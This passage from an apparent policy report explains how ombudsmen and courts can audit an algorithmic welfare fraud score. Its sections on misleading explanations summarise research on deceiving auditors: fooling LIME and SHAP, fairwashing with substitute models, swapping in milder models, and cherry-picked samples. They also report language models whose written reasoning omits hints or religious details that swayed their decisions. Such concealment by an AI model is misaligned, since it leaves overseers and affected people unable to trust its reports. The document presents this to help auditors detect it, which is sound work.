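Most bodies would probably do best with a shared testing unit and at least one technically trained person of their own. Without that person, a body may not know what to ask the unit for, or notice when a test has measured something other than what matters to Ms A. Court-appointed experts are still useful when the parties dispute the unit's results. In every arrangement, the reviewing body has to draw the legal conclusion itself. For example, the unit can report that the software selects foreign-born tenants 1.4 times as often as others with similar files, but the body has to decide whether this is unlawful discrimination.

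### Lists, definitions and judges

Legislators can grant the right by naming the bodies, by defining the kind of body that qualifies, or by having a judge authorise each request. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, each member state draws up a list of bodies. Ireland's list, for example, includes its Ombudsman and its human rights commission. An operator that receives a request can check whether the sender is on the list, which leaves little room for dispute. But a government that writes the list is choosing who may examine the systems it buys. It can leave out an ombudsman who has been critical, or forget to add a new body.

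Under a functional definition, any public body that meets the tests can request an explanation. The Paris Principles similarly base a commission's access to information on what it needs for its work. A functional definition covers new institutions automatically and makes it harder for a government to exclude a critic. But an operator can dispute the body's status before answering. Ms A's city might argue for months about whether the equality body is independent enough while her benefit remains suspended.

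Operators could also dispute whether the law covers the software. *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025) warns that organisations may claim that systems used in the public sector fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI, and urges equality bodies to read the definition without regard to the particular technique. A better-drafted right would avoid the problem by applying to any automated decision, since Ms A could lose her home through a simple points system as easily as through a neural network.

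A judge can tailor access to the case, for example by letting an expert run 200 test files without seeing the source code. Judicial authorisation also suits applicants who meet only some of the qualifying criteria, such as a trade union or a university researcher with a good reason to ask. If it were the only route, however, it would be slow and expensive, and it could shut out applicants with valid concerns, because a judge will normally want some evidence that the system is faulty and the applicant may need access to find it.

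The three methods work better together. The legislature, rather than the ministry that buys or promotes AI, should name the main bodies in a statute, and removing one should require another statute. A functional definition can then admit bodies that the legislature overlooked. There should be a short deadline for any challenge, and a duty to preserve the records in the meantime. A judge should decide requests from everyone else, as well as any operator's objection that a particular demand is excessive. Ms A's ombudsman could then write to the city on the day she complains, while the caseworkers' union would have to persuade a judge or take its concerns to a body that already has access.

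## What each kind of access lets a body find out

An ombudsman who has the right to examine Ms A's score still has to decide what to ask for. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares four kinds of access. With black-box access, an examiner can submit inputs to a system and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability behind a yes-or-no decision. White-box access covers the whole model, including its parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built and use the system, such as documentation, source code and training data.

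How much access a body needs depends on what it wants to find out. Casper and colleagues consider queries alone too weak for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call queries the necessary minimum and think full access is often unnecessary. They nonetheless agree that queries cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues also write largely about powerful general-purpose models, which examiners search for rare and dangerous behaviour. Most disputes about a fraud score concern its ordinary behaviour, so queries are more useful there.

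### Documentation

Documentation of the whole system is the easiest to provide, since a careful operator already has it, and it can be enough to raise serious doubts. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the files on a fraud score that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to choose welfare recipients for investigation. The case closely parallels Ms A's. The score had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at predicting fraud than picking people at random.

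Documentation describes a system as its writers understood it at the time. Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, covers Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. According to the entry, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city had some basis for this claim, because it had found a bias against applicants with a migration background and retrained the model to reduce it. It then used the model on real applications for three months in 2023. Lighthouse Reports later found that in this pilot the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and that it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Amsterdam shelved the project. An ombudsman who had read only the register would have relied on an assessment that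 was honest but out of date.

### The record of one decision

A good record of Ms A's case would contain the data held about her when she was scored, the version of the software, the threshold, her score, and what the caseworker did and when. Suppose she scored 66 and the threshold for investigation was 60. The record shows two house moves, but it also wrongly lists an address where she never lived and a rent payment that the previous tenant missed. The ombudsman can find both errors by comparing the record with her tenancy papers.

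The record can also help settle whether the caseworker was meaningfully involved. If it shows the caseworker had Ms A's file open for 20 seconds and signed 40 suspensions that morning, the city will struggle to argue that the caseworker made a real decision.

Retrieving one record takes little work if the city kept it. But the ombudsman cannot tell from that record whether the two errors changed the result, or how the software treats other people.

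### Records of many decisions

Suppose an equality body suspects that the software flags foreign-born tenants too often. In fact, it has flagged 600 of the 5,000 foreign-born tenants the city has scored (12%) and 400 of the 5,000 other tenants (8%).

The equality body starts with the complaints it has received. If a tenth of the flagged people complain, it has 60 files from foreign-born tenants and 40 from others. These numbers don't by themselves show bias, because the body would have the same numbers if the software had flagged 500 people in each group and the foreign-born tenants had complained more readily. Complaint files also cover only people the software flagged, so the body can't calculate the rate at which each group was flagged without knowing how many people in that group the software scored but did not flag.

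*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows that complaints can still support a conclusion if the body also knows the group's share of everyone scored and a limit on how much more readily its members complain. Foreign-born tenants make up 60% of complaints and 50% of those scored, a ratio of 1.2. If the body can establish that flagged foreign-born tenants are at most 1.1 times as likely to complain as flagged tenants in general, then the software flags foreign-born tenants at no less than 1.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.09, times the average rate. If the limit is 1.25, the result falls to 0.96, which doesn't show that they are flagged more often than average. These calculations don't allow for chance, which matters with only 100 complaints. Complaints are therefore usually weak proof, but they are a good reason to ask for better data.

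The body next asks the city for a random sample of 50 tenants from each group, whether flagged or not. If the sample matches the true rates, it contains six flagged foreign-born tenants and four others. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (0.12 − 0.08) ÷ √(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 0.04 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 0.67

Here 0.10 is the overall share of people flagged and 0.90 is the share not flagged. By convention, a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so a result of 0.67 is not evidence of bias. It is not evidence of fairness either, because a sample this small would detect a real gap of four percentage points only about one time in ten.

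| Tenants per group | Flagged, if the sample matches the true rates | z | What the body can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 and 4 | 0.67 | Nothing |
| 880 | 106 and 70 | 2.8 | The gap is significant; samples of this size detect a real gap this large about 80% of the time |
| 5,000 | 600 and 400 | 6.7 | Chance is a very unlikely explanation; the gap is probably between 2.8 and 5.2 points |

Researchers commonly plan studies to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). An operator that offers 50 files per group may appear co-operative while making it very unlikely that anyone will find the problem.

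In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits under such limits using American data on reoffending and health insurance. Results became unreliable with fewer than 1,000 people in total. When the true gap between Black and white people was seven points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 showed the wrong group as disadvantaged. Poor data distorted results even in large samples. Auditors tended to underestimate large gaps if an important input was missing when they ran the model. Synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, consistently hid or shrank the disparities. A body should therefore refuse synthetic data for this purpose, even if they help protect privacy.

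Simple counts did much better. Zaccour and colleagues found that tables of correct and incorrect predictions for each group gave accurate results from large samples, even after the operator added some random noise to protect individuals. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such tables when it investigated the tax administration's childcare benefit algorithm, and its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government. But the operator and the body have to choose the comparisons in advance. With only counts by country of birth, the equality body could not check whether the gap is wider among young tenants, or whether house moves account for it.

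Even a precisely measured gap needs interpretation. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, describe the American four-fifths rule, under which an employer that hires one group at less than 80% of another group's rate may be discriminating. If it hires 50% of men and 20% of women, the ratio is 0.4. In Ms A's city, the result depends on which shares are compared. Dividing the shares of people flagged, 8% and 12%, gives 0.67, which fails, but dividing the shares left alone, 88% and 92%, gives 0.96, which passes. The ratio also ignores sample size, so six flags against four would fail as badly as 600 against 400. Kirat and colleagues note that lawyers and statisticians dispute the rule's relevance. A body would do better to report both rates and the uncertainty around them.

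The equality body might also want to know how often the flags are wrong. The first version of Amsterdam's model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones for investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports. Among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 40% of the Dutch applicants and 33% of the non-Dutch ones. A body needs the results of investigations as well as the flags to see both patterns. For people whom the software cleared, those results will exist only if the city investigates some of them at random.

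Bulk records are harder to provide than a single file. Someone has to extract and check them, they contain personal data about thousands of people, and the city may never have recorded the characteristic the body wants to compare.

### Submitting test cases

Past records cover only people who applied. A body that can submit its own cases can also test what would have happened if one fact had been different, which is called counterfactual testing. For example, the ombudsman can change one input in Ms A's file, keep the rest the same and run it through the version of the system that scored her.

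| Change to Ms A's file | Score | Above 60? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | Yes |
| One house move instead of two | 57 | No |
| Born in the country | 59 | No |
| Correct address | 63 | Yes |
| Missed rent payment removed | 62 | Yes |
| Correct address and missed payment removed | 59 | No |

One fewer house move would have cleared her, but she did move twice, so this result shows what the software reacts to, not an error in her file. Changing her country of birth would also have cleared her, which is evidence of discrimination. Correcting either of the two errors in her file alone leaves her above the threshold, so each looks harmless, but together they account for her selection. The ombudsman should therefore correct all the errors first and then vary the remaining inputs one at a time. Some changes produce an impossible file, such as a 25-year-old tenant with 20 years of rent payments, and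 the software's response to it means little.

The same method works for a whole population. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. This isolated the effect of the gender input. The journalists also compared the actual men and women, whose files differed in other ways. A body looking for indirect discrimination, such as bias through data on house moves, needs this second comparison.

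The number of queries a body needs depends on how much of the model's output it can see. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) simulated an auditor who submits cases one by one until the evidence is strong enough to decide whether the gap between men and women exceeds a tolerance of five percentage points. With a true gap of about nine points, the auditor needed 2,349 queries on average when seeing only decisions, and 708 when seeing the raw scores that the model calculates before converting them to probabilities. With a gap of 17 points, the auditor needed 191 and 77 respectively.

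Seeing the raw scores did not bring this saving on every measure. When the measure considered only people who should get the favourable result, the auditor usually could not reach a conclusion about gaps of about eight points, even with the scores. Raw scores also measure something slightly different from decisions, because two groups can have different average scores and still receive the same decisions.

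A legal tolerance makes small gaps hard to prove. If the law allowed a difference of three points, the equality body would need about 14,000 tenants per group, instead of 880, for an 80% chance of showing that the four-point gap in Ms A's city was too large. The city has only 10,000 tenants in total. A legislator who sets a tolerance should check whether a reviewing body could detect a breach of it.

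Once the company has set up a test copy, each query costs it very little. But unlimited queries could help someone work out how the model calculates scores, so the company may reasonably ask for a limit that still leaves the body enough queries to answer its question.

The body must also consider whether the answers are genuine. Cen and Alur write that query results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the operator supplies the real system and does not alter its answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer that answers a query about one person with the model's response to another. They trained detectors on about 1,050 small models to spot the substitution, then tested them on other models. Detectors that saw only the yes-or-no output did no better than guessing, however many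 queries they had. Access to the raw score and the model's internal calculations improved detection by about 0.19 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

For measuring a gap between groups, however, Goyal and colleagues found that more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing capacity to use them, while more access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. They tested simple models with five inputs, so the exact figures will not carry over to a real fraud score. The reason for the difference probably will, because a gap between groups is measured from the model's outputs, and a false output can look just like a true one.

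If the city keeps good records, the ombudsman can do an easier check: mix in files that the software scored months ago and see whether the scores match. This would expose a company that had substituted a milder version, but not one that recognised the old files and treated them differently. To rule that out, someone from the reviewing body has to watch the real software run.

### Source code, parameters and training data

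Demands to "open the algorithm" often focus on source code, which is very informative for some systems. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities used an older fraud scorecard that consisted of a spreadsheet and a script. Lighthouse Reports obtained these files for *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* and could reconstruct the calculation just by reading them, because they contained the rules. The risk indicators included working as a taxi driver and living in a low-income neighbourhood.

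Rotterdam's newer system learned its rules from data. Its code was used to build 500 small decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person, and each new tree corrected mistakes made by the earlier ones. The computer derived the questions and the values for each answer from past investigations and stored them in a model file separate from the code. If another city ran the same code on its own data, it would get different trees. Someone with only the code could not tell whether a second house move raises or lowers a score.

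Training data alone have a similar weakness because, as Cen and Alur point out, the same data can produce many different models. A body that cannot get the real model can train a copy as a fallback if it has the data and knows the type of model and its settings. Zaccour and colleagues found that audits of such copies can be reliable. But training uses a large part of the data, so the auditors in the reoffending example would have needed about 160% more.

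The code still helps a body find out what happens before and after the model calculates a score. For example, the city's data program might count a move between two flats in the same building as a change of address. An ombudsman who types "two moves" into a test form would miss this mistake, because it happens before that point. Casper and colleagues similarly object that testing the whole system as one unit conceals which component caused a problem.

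With the model's parameters, an engineer can follow Ms A's file through every tree and see where the points came from. With the training data, a body can examine what the software learned to predict. In Rotterdam, the "fraud" cases included people who had broken the rules by accident. In Amsterdam, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports was not surprised that a model trained on such data flagged too many people, and a body could not have found that cause by querying the model alone.

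This material is also the most sensitive. Lighthouse Reports took nearly two years to get everything from Rotterdam. For privacy reasons, the city refused to release the training data, but it later disclosed the data by accident in the code of a web page of charts. A reviewing body can reduce the risk of disclosure by working on the operator's premises, or through a connection that lets it run analyses without copying the model.

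### Staff and a working test environment

Some facts aren't recorded in any file, so a body has to ask about them. Rotterdam's code included a script to test whether the model flagged certain groups too often, but the city confirmed, when Lighthouse Reports asked, that it had not used the script. Someone who read only the code would naturally have assumed that it had.

Interviews are the best way to find out why the company treats moving house as a sign of fraud, who chose the threshold, and whether caseworkers feel free to disagree with a high score. People may misremember or protect themselves, so the body should read the records first and ask about specific entries. For example, if a caseworker claims to check every file carefully but the records show a review that took 20 seconds, the body can ask the caseworker to explain the difference.

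A working test environment is a complete copy of the system, including the programs that prepare the data and the screen the caseworker sees. Examiners can run cases through the whole system, watch an official handle a high score, and inspect its inner workings when something odd happens. They need the version the city uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for examining the most advanced AI models, likewise lists access to deployed versions and to the tools developers use to monitor them as things auditors may require.

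This kind of access is the most expensive because the operator has to build or lend the environment, keep it secure and free its engineers to answer questions. Other industries accept that burden when the danger is great enough. Casper and colleagues mention the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. A single complaint about a city's fraud score rarely justifies a similar effort, but the effort might be justified if 40 cities use the software and earlier tests have produced answers that nobody can explain.

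Operators sometimes offer, as a compromise, to run tests that the body designs. Amsterdam did this for Lighthouse Reports, returning only totals so that no personal data left the city. This worked, but it was slow, and the journalists had to trust the city's figures. An ombudsman with legal powers could send someone to watch the tests being run.

### The least access for each question

A body should start with the least intrusive access that can answer its question, and seek more only if the answer is incomplete or doubtful. That access is useful only if someone kept the right records before the dispute began.

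| Question | Least access needed | What the operator must already have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Were the data about Ms A wrong? | The record of her decision | Her data as they stood when the software scored her, and their sources |
| Did the caseworker really decide? | The record of her decision and the caseworker's other cases; interviews if these are unclear | Times, documents opened, and cases in which the caseworker departed from the score |
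| What would have changed her result? | Test cases | A working copy of the version that scored her, and the threshold |
| Does the software flag one group more often? | Counts for everyone scored, by group | Results for people it did not flag; data on group membership |
| Is it wrong more often about one group? | The same counts, with the results of investigations | Those results, including some for people it cleared |
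| Why does it treat the groups differently? | Training data, code and parameters | All three, as they were when the company built that version |
| Are the operator's test answers genuine? | Comparison with old scores; a supervised run if doubts remain | Records of past scores that nobody can alter unnoticed |
| What did the developers know and intend? | Internal documents and interviews | Early test results, including unfavourable ones, and the reasons for design choices |

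The city of Amsterdam was unusually open and wanted to help, but its records were incomplete, and it could not reproduce how it had divided its data for training and testing. When it repeated part of its analysis of the retrained model, the figures differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although Lighthouse Reports found the conclusions substantially the same. A less trusting examiner might have suspected manipulation, and the city could not have proved otherwise.

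Ordinary office practice can destroy evidence too. If the city corrects Ms A's address after she complains and overwrites the old one, a new run will give 63 and the original 66 will look like a mistake. The city should store a copy of the inputs with each score. If the company updates its software every month and keeps only the latest version, the ombudsman can test that version but not the one used for her in March.

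The city cannot keep everything itself, because the company holds the model and its training data. An outside regulator usually starts with only inputs and outputs, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI failures. The city's contract should therefore require the company to preserve each version of the model, with its code and training data, and to provide them to a reviewing body. The city and the company should both keep their records until the deadline for challenging decisions made with that version has passed and any challenge has ended.

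## When the explanation a body receives is wrong

Suppose the ombudsman asks why Ms A scored 66, and the company answers that her house moves were the main reason and her country of birth made no difference. If that answer is wrong, someone may have lied, but honest engineers could also have produced it by applying a standard method correctly.

### How an honest explanation can mislead

A complex model turns a file into a score through thousands of small calculations and keeps no list of reasons. Engineers therefore use a separate program to estimate afterwards which items mattered. LIME, described earlier, and SHAP are both feature attribution methods, which give each item in the file a number for its contribution to the result. SHAP works in three steps:

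1. Choose a reference group, such as all the city's tenants, and calculate its average score.
2. Replace items in Ms A's file with values from the reference group, in many combinations, and record how the score changes.
3. Average the changes for each item, so that the contributions add up to the difference between her score and the group's average.

Suppose the software adds 9 points for each house move and 7 points for being born abroad. Half the city's tenants are foreign-born. Foreign-born tenants have moved 0.8 times on average and the others 0.2 times, so the average across all tenants is 0.5.

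| Method | House moves | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 9 for each move | 7 |
| SHAP, comparing Ms A with all tenants | 9 × (2 − 0.5) = 13.5 | 7 × (1 − 0.5) = 3.5 |
| SHAP, comparing her with foreign-born tenants | 9 × (2 − 0.8) = 10.8 | 7 × (1 − 1) = 0 |

All three rows are correct. The last one explains why Ms A scored higher than other foreign-born tenants. Her country of birth can't explain that because they share it. But the ombudsman wanted to know why the city selected her, and without those 7 points she would have scored 59, below the threshold of 60.

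In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) show the same effect of the reference group in a small example. They also applied four accepted explanation methods to one prediction about a person's income and got markedly different explanations. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a result, so nobody can say which explanation is right.

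Specialists have no agreed way to choose between explanation methods that disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses described using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. Both groups were small, but the results suggest that a company's choice of method may be little more than habit.

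The ombudsman can avoid much of this by asking a narrower question, such as "Would you have selected her if she had been born here?" That question has only one answer for a given model and file, while "How much did her country of birth contribute?" has several. If the company still reports how much each factor contributed, it should state the method, settings and reference group it used.

### Simplified substitute models

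Engineers can also explain a whole system by imitating it. They run many files through the system and train a simple model, such as a short list of if-then rules, to reproduce the results. The reviewing body then reads the rules instead of the original system. If the rules match the system's results for only 90% of people, the explanation is false for the other 10%, even though no one has lied.

An operator can also choose a substitute model because it looks fairer than the one actually in use. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, trained a complex model on American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The shares of men and women it classed as high earners differed by 13 percentage points. The researchers then generated hundreds of rule lists and looked for one that imitated the model but had a smaller gap. The best one matched 90.8% of the model's decisions,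 with a gap of 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important input to the original model and the least important to the substitute.

The method worked less well on data about reoffending, where the best substitute matched only 74.8% of decisions, a rate low enough that a careful body would question it. But a later study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that these flattering substitutes can also match decisions about people outside the group for whom the operator made them, so a body may not detect a substitute by testing it on a few new files.

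A better check is to ask for the files of everyone on whom the substitute and the real system disagree, because those files should reveal any discrimination the substitute hides. In the census example, the 9.2% of people whom the two models treat differently account for the whole difference between 13 points and 5.8 points.

### Explanations arranged to look harmless

Feature attribution can be manipulated too. LIME and SHAP work by scoring altered files, many of which don't resemble any real person's. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built systems that discriminated when scoring real files but not when scoring the artificial ones. The discriminatory decisions depended only on race in two datasets and only on gender in the third. With the simplest version of the method, LIME ranked a harmless item as the most important for everyone tested in two datasets and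 for 91% of people in the third. The method worked against SHAP in 84% to 100% of cases, although the systems built to fool SHAP reproduced the discriminatory decisions less exactly.

An ombudsman's test files could reveal their source in the same way, so they should look like real applications and, if possible, reach the system among real ones.

Even without such a disguise, a body can't detect a lie from one explanation. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the operator to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. For any single person, the bouncer can invent an innocent rule that fits the result. The lie becomes visible only when someone else with the same shoes gets in.

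Le Merrer and Trédan looked for such contradictions in models trained on German credit data by swapping sensitive details between applicants and leaving everything else unchanged. Changing four details at once (employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner) reversed 4.25% of results, while changing only sex and marital status reversed 0.27%. If a share p of pairs would reveal a contradiction, the chance of finding at least one in n pairs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 99% chance therefore takes 107 pairs at the 4.25% rate and 1,704 at the 0.27% rate. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, but those numbers correspond to a 99.9% chance.

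They conclude that detection is hard, which is true for Ms A, who has one file and no access to the software. But a body with a test copy can easily run a few thousand pairs.

More recent work examines how operators choose between true explanations, the "explanation hacking" that Huang and Grote warned about. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an operator that claims always to report the change that alters the fewest items in a person's file, but avoids any change involving sex, marital status or family relationships. An auditor who had the operator's code found nothing wrong in 10 cases, but checking 100 cases revealed eight in which the operator had passed over a better explanation. At that rate, a random sample of 10 has a 43% chance of missing the problem (0.92¹⁰).

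The quality of the explanations does not reveal the selection either. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, and in 25 pairs the run that avoided sensitive items needed fewer changes on average, only because the search involves chance. They recommend setting the procedure in advance instead of trying to detect selection afterwards. A regulator could do this by specifying which explanations every operator must report, including any in which changing a protected characteristic alone would reverse the result.

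Bordt and colleagues argue that the operator and the person challenging a decision have opposed interests, so the operator will pick whichever plausible explanation is hardest to contest. They also argue that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the operator's explanations and test the system directly.

This is good advice for finding discrimination, but queries can't show people's reasons, such as why the city set the threshold at 60. The body should also ask for the operator's account and then test it. The account gives the body specific claims to check, and if one is false, the body has a reason to distrust the others.

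### Reasons written by a language model

Suppose the city replaces the score with a language model that reads Ms A's file and writes a recommendation with reasons. The recommendation may read like a conscientious official's note. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the operator can save that reasoning even if Ms A never sees it. An ombudsman might reasonably expect the saved reasoning to show what determined the recommendation.

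A model's explanation often leaves out something that influenced its decision. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 reasoning models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The hint appeared in both the reasoning and the final answer in 32.4% of these cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The share of cases with the hint only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models.

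These figures probably overstate how often the models disclosed a hint's influence. Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning, and a model can mention a hint without disclosing that it followed it. On the other hand, keyword searches miss paraphrases, and some models may have reached the wrong answer without using the hint. An earlier Anthropic study, which Young summarises, found that reasoning models disclosed the influence of some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

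*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one respect. These decisions are closer to housing benefit decisions than exam questions are. In one loan test, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion led Claude Sonnet 4 to approve members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the religious detail reversed the decision, religion appeared as a reason in only 12.4% of the model's responses. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem when rejecting the application and as acceptable when approving it.

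Newer models have since replaced several of those in both studies, so the percentages may not apply to whatever the city buys. The ombudsman would still face the problem that a sensible paragraph about Ms A's debts could accompany a decision based on something else.

Other research is more favourable to models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case, and reports that models' own explanations do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also reports that they helped both human participants and language models acting as judges, though how much depended on how the researchers constructed the similar cases.

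These results are compatible with the worrying ones, because an explanation that never mentions religion can still improve predictions about most decisions if religion changes only a few in a hundred. A model's written reasoning is a useful guide to its usual behaviour, but a factor's absence from that reasoning is weak evidence that it played no part. The ombudsman should ask for the saved reasoning as well as the final text, because the reasoning is more likely to mention such a factor, and should check both.

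### Checking the operator's account

The ombudsman can begin by reproducing the original decision. Running Ms A's stored inputs through the version that scored her in March should give 66. If it doesn't, the city has to explain the difference before anyone relies on further tests. Reproducing an explanation proves less. As Hinns and colleagues point out, it shows that the stated procedure can produce that explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the operator tried other procedures and discarded the results.

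Language models make results harder to reproduce because the same model can give different answers and different explanations for an identical input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). The city should keep the exact text it sent to the model, including its instructions, along with the model version and settings, so that the ombudsman can run the case many times. If 55 of 100 runs recommend an investigation and 45 don't, no single rerun can confirm or refute the original result. But the split would show that chance played a large part in Ms A's selection, which no explanation of her file would have revealed.

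Next, the ombudsman can turn each claim in the account into a prediction and test it. If the company says that country of birth made no difference, changing it should not change the score. In Ms A's case the score falls from 66 to 59, so the claim is false. If the company says that the missed rent payment was decisive, removing it should clear her. Her score is then 62, which does not clear her, so that claim is also false. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to language models by asking a model for a change that would reverse its answer and checking whether it does.

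When the ombudsman looks beyond Ms A's file, the city should not choose the cases. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) simulated an operator that picks a flattering sample and tries to make it look representative. They measured fairness with the ratio from the American four-fifths rule, which treats anything under 0.8 as suspect. In one dataset the true ratio was 0.67, the same as for the flagged tenants in Ms A's city. The operator could present a tenth of the data with a ratio of 0.95 and pass all seven statistical tests of whether the sample was representative. With a fifth of the data, it could still reach 0.84.

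In another dataset, with a true ratio of 0.30, the best undetected sample reached only 0.37. Larger samples also left less room for manipulation, but the ombudsman can remove the opportunity altogether by drawing a random sample. The ombudsman should first obtain a numbered list of every case and compare its length with an independent figure, such as the number of benefit claims in the city's accounts, in case the city has left awkward cases off. The ombudsman should then pick numbers at random and request those files.

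The tested system also has to be the one the city uses. The main safeguards, described earlier, are comparing results with old scores and watching a live run. An examiner can also copy the software from the city's own server rather than accept the company's copy. Testing one language model reveals little about another, even a close competitor. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), 14 of 18 models rated Black applicants for credit higher than otherwise identical white applicants, but Claude Sonnet 5 rated Black applicants lower. A company could truthfully report a test of one model while the city uses another with the opposite bias.

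### Cryptographic commitments and proofs

Cryptography can make some of these checks more reliable. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. The company can deposit the hash of each model version with a regulator before the city uses that version, and doing so reveals nothing about the model. In a dispute, the ombudsman calculates the hash of the model that the company hands over and compares it with the deposited one. If the company has substituted a milder model, the two hashes will differ.

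The city can commit to its records in the same way, by depositing a hash of each file and score on the day of the decision. It should first add a long random number to each record, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short record and confirm the guess by calculating its hash.

A matching hash shows that the model is the one the company deposited, but not that the city ran it on Ms A's file. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can demonstrate that the committed model, applied to the committed file, gives 66, without showing the model to the person checking. Kroll and colleagues proposed combining commitments with such proofs in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), so that an authority could show it had applied the same rule to everyone while keeping the rule secret. Le Merrer and Trédan also called for cryptographic protocols to make explanations provable. Researchers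 have since built proofs for machine-learning models, but producing one takes far more computing than the original calculation, which is a serious obstacle for large language models.

Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation. The software can correctly process a wrong address or consistently apply a discriminatory rule to everyone. A proof that the company calculated SHAP contributions correctly would not show that it chose a sensible reference group. No proof would show whether the caseworker read the file, or reveal a decision that the city never recorded.

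If the ombudsman can examine the model in confidence, hashes provide most of the benefit of proofs with very little effort, because the ombudsman can rerun the case. Proofs are more useful when no outsider may see the model, or when thousands of people each want assurance that the city used the same version for them. In either case, the company and the city have to deposit the hashes before the dispute begins, since a hash made afterwards could come from a model they prepared for the ombudsman.

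## Courts and tribunals

If the city won't explain the suspension, Ms A can go to court, and the judge's orders bind the city. In most countries a judge can obtain documents that an authority does not want to disclose. The company's software is harder to obtain, and how hard depends on the country and the kind of claim Ms A brings.

In 2026, the *Italian Journal of Public Law* published a comparison of eleven legal systems, based on invented disputes. In one, a local authority refuses Ms Tramp a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program has given a negative opinion, and the authority adds only that a licence would be contrary to the public interest. Zußner and Wang (2026) answer for Austria and China in *Case 2*, and specialists in the other nine systems answer the same questions. In another dispute, a state uses an algorithm to assign newly recruited teachers to schools.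 It sends Caius, a high-ranking teacher, far from home, while some lower-ranking teachers get their first choice. Zußner (2026) answers for Austria in *Case 3*, and specialists answer for the other ten systems.

### How evidence about software reaches a judge

In much of continental Europe, a judge starts with the administrative file, the papers the authority collected while making its decision. The authority sends the file to the court, and the claimant can usually read it. Ms A's file would probably contain the caseworker's notes and might contain her score, but it would not contain the model, because the city never had it.

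English and American judges can order disclosure, which Americans call discovery. One party asks the other for relevant documents, and the judge settles any dispute about what the other party must hand over. This can produce internal emails and test results that no official would have put in a file. But the party asking has to show why the documents matter, because courts in both countries refuse "fishing expeditions", requests made in the hope of finding something useful. The company may have to join the case if it holds the documents. Gordon Anthony, who answers for the UK in *Case 2*, expects a court to hear arguments about commercial secrets before deciding, and says it might have to hold large parts of the hearing in private and without Ms Tramp.

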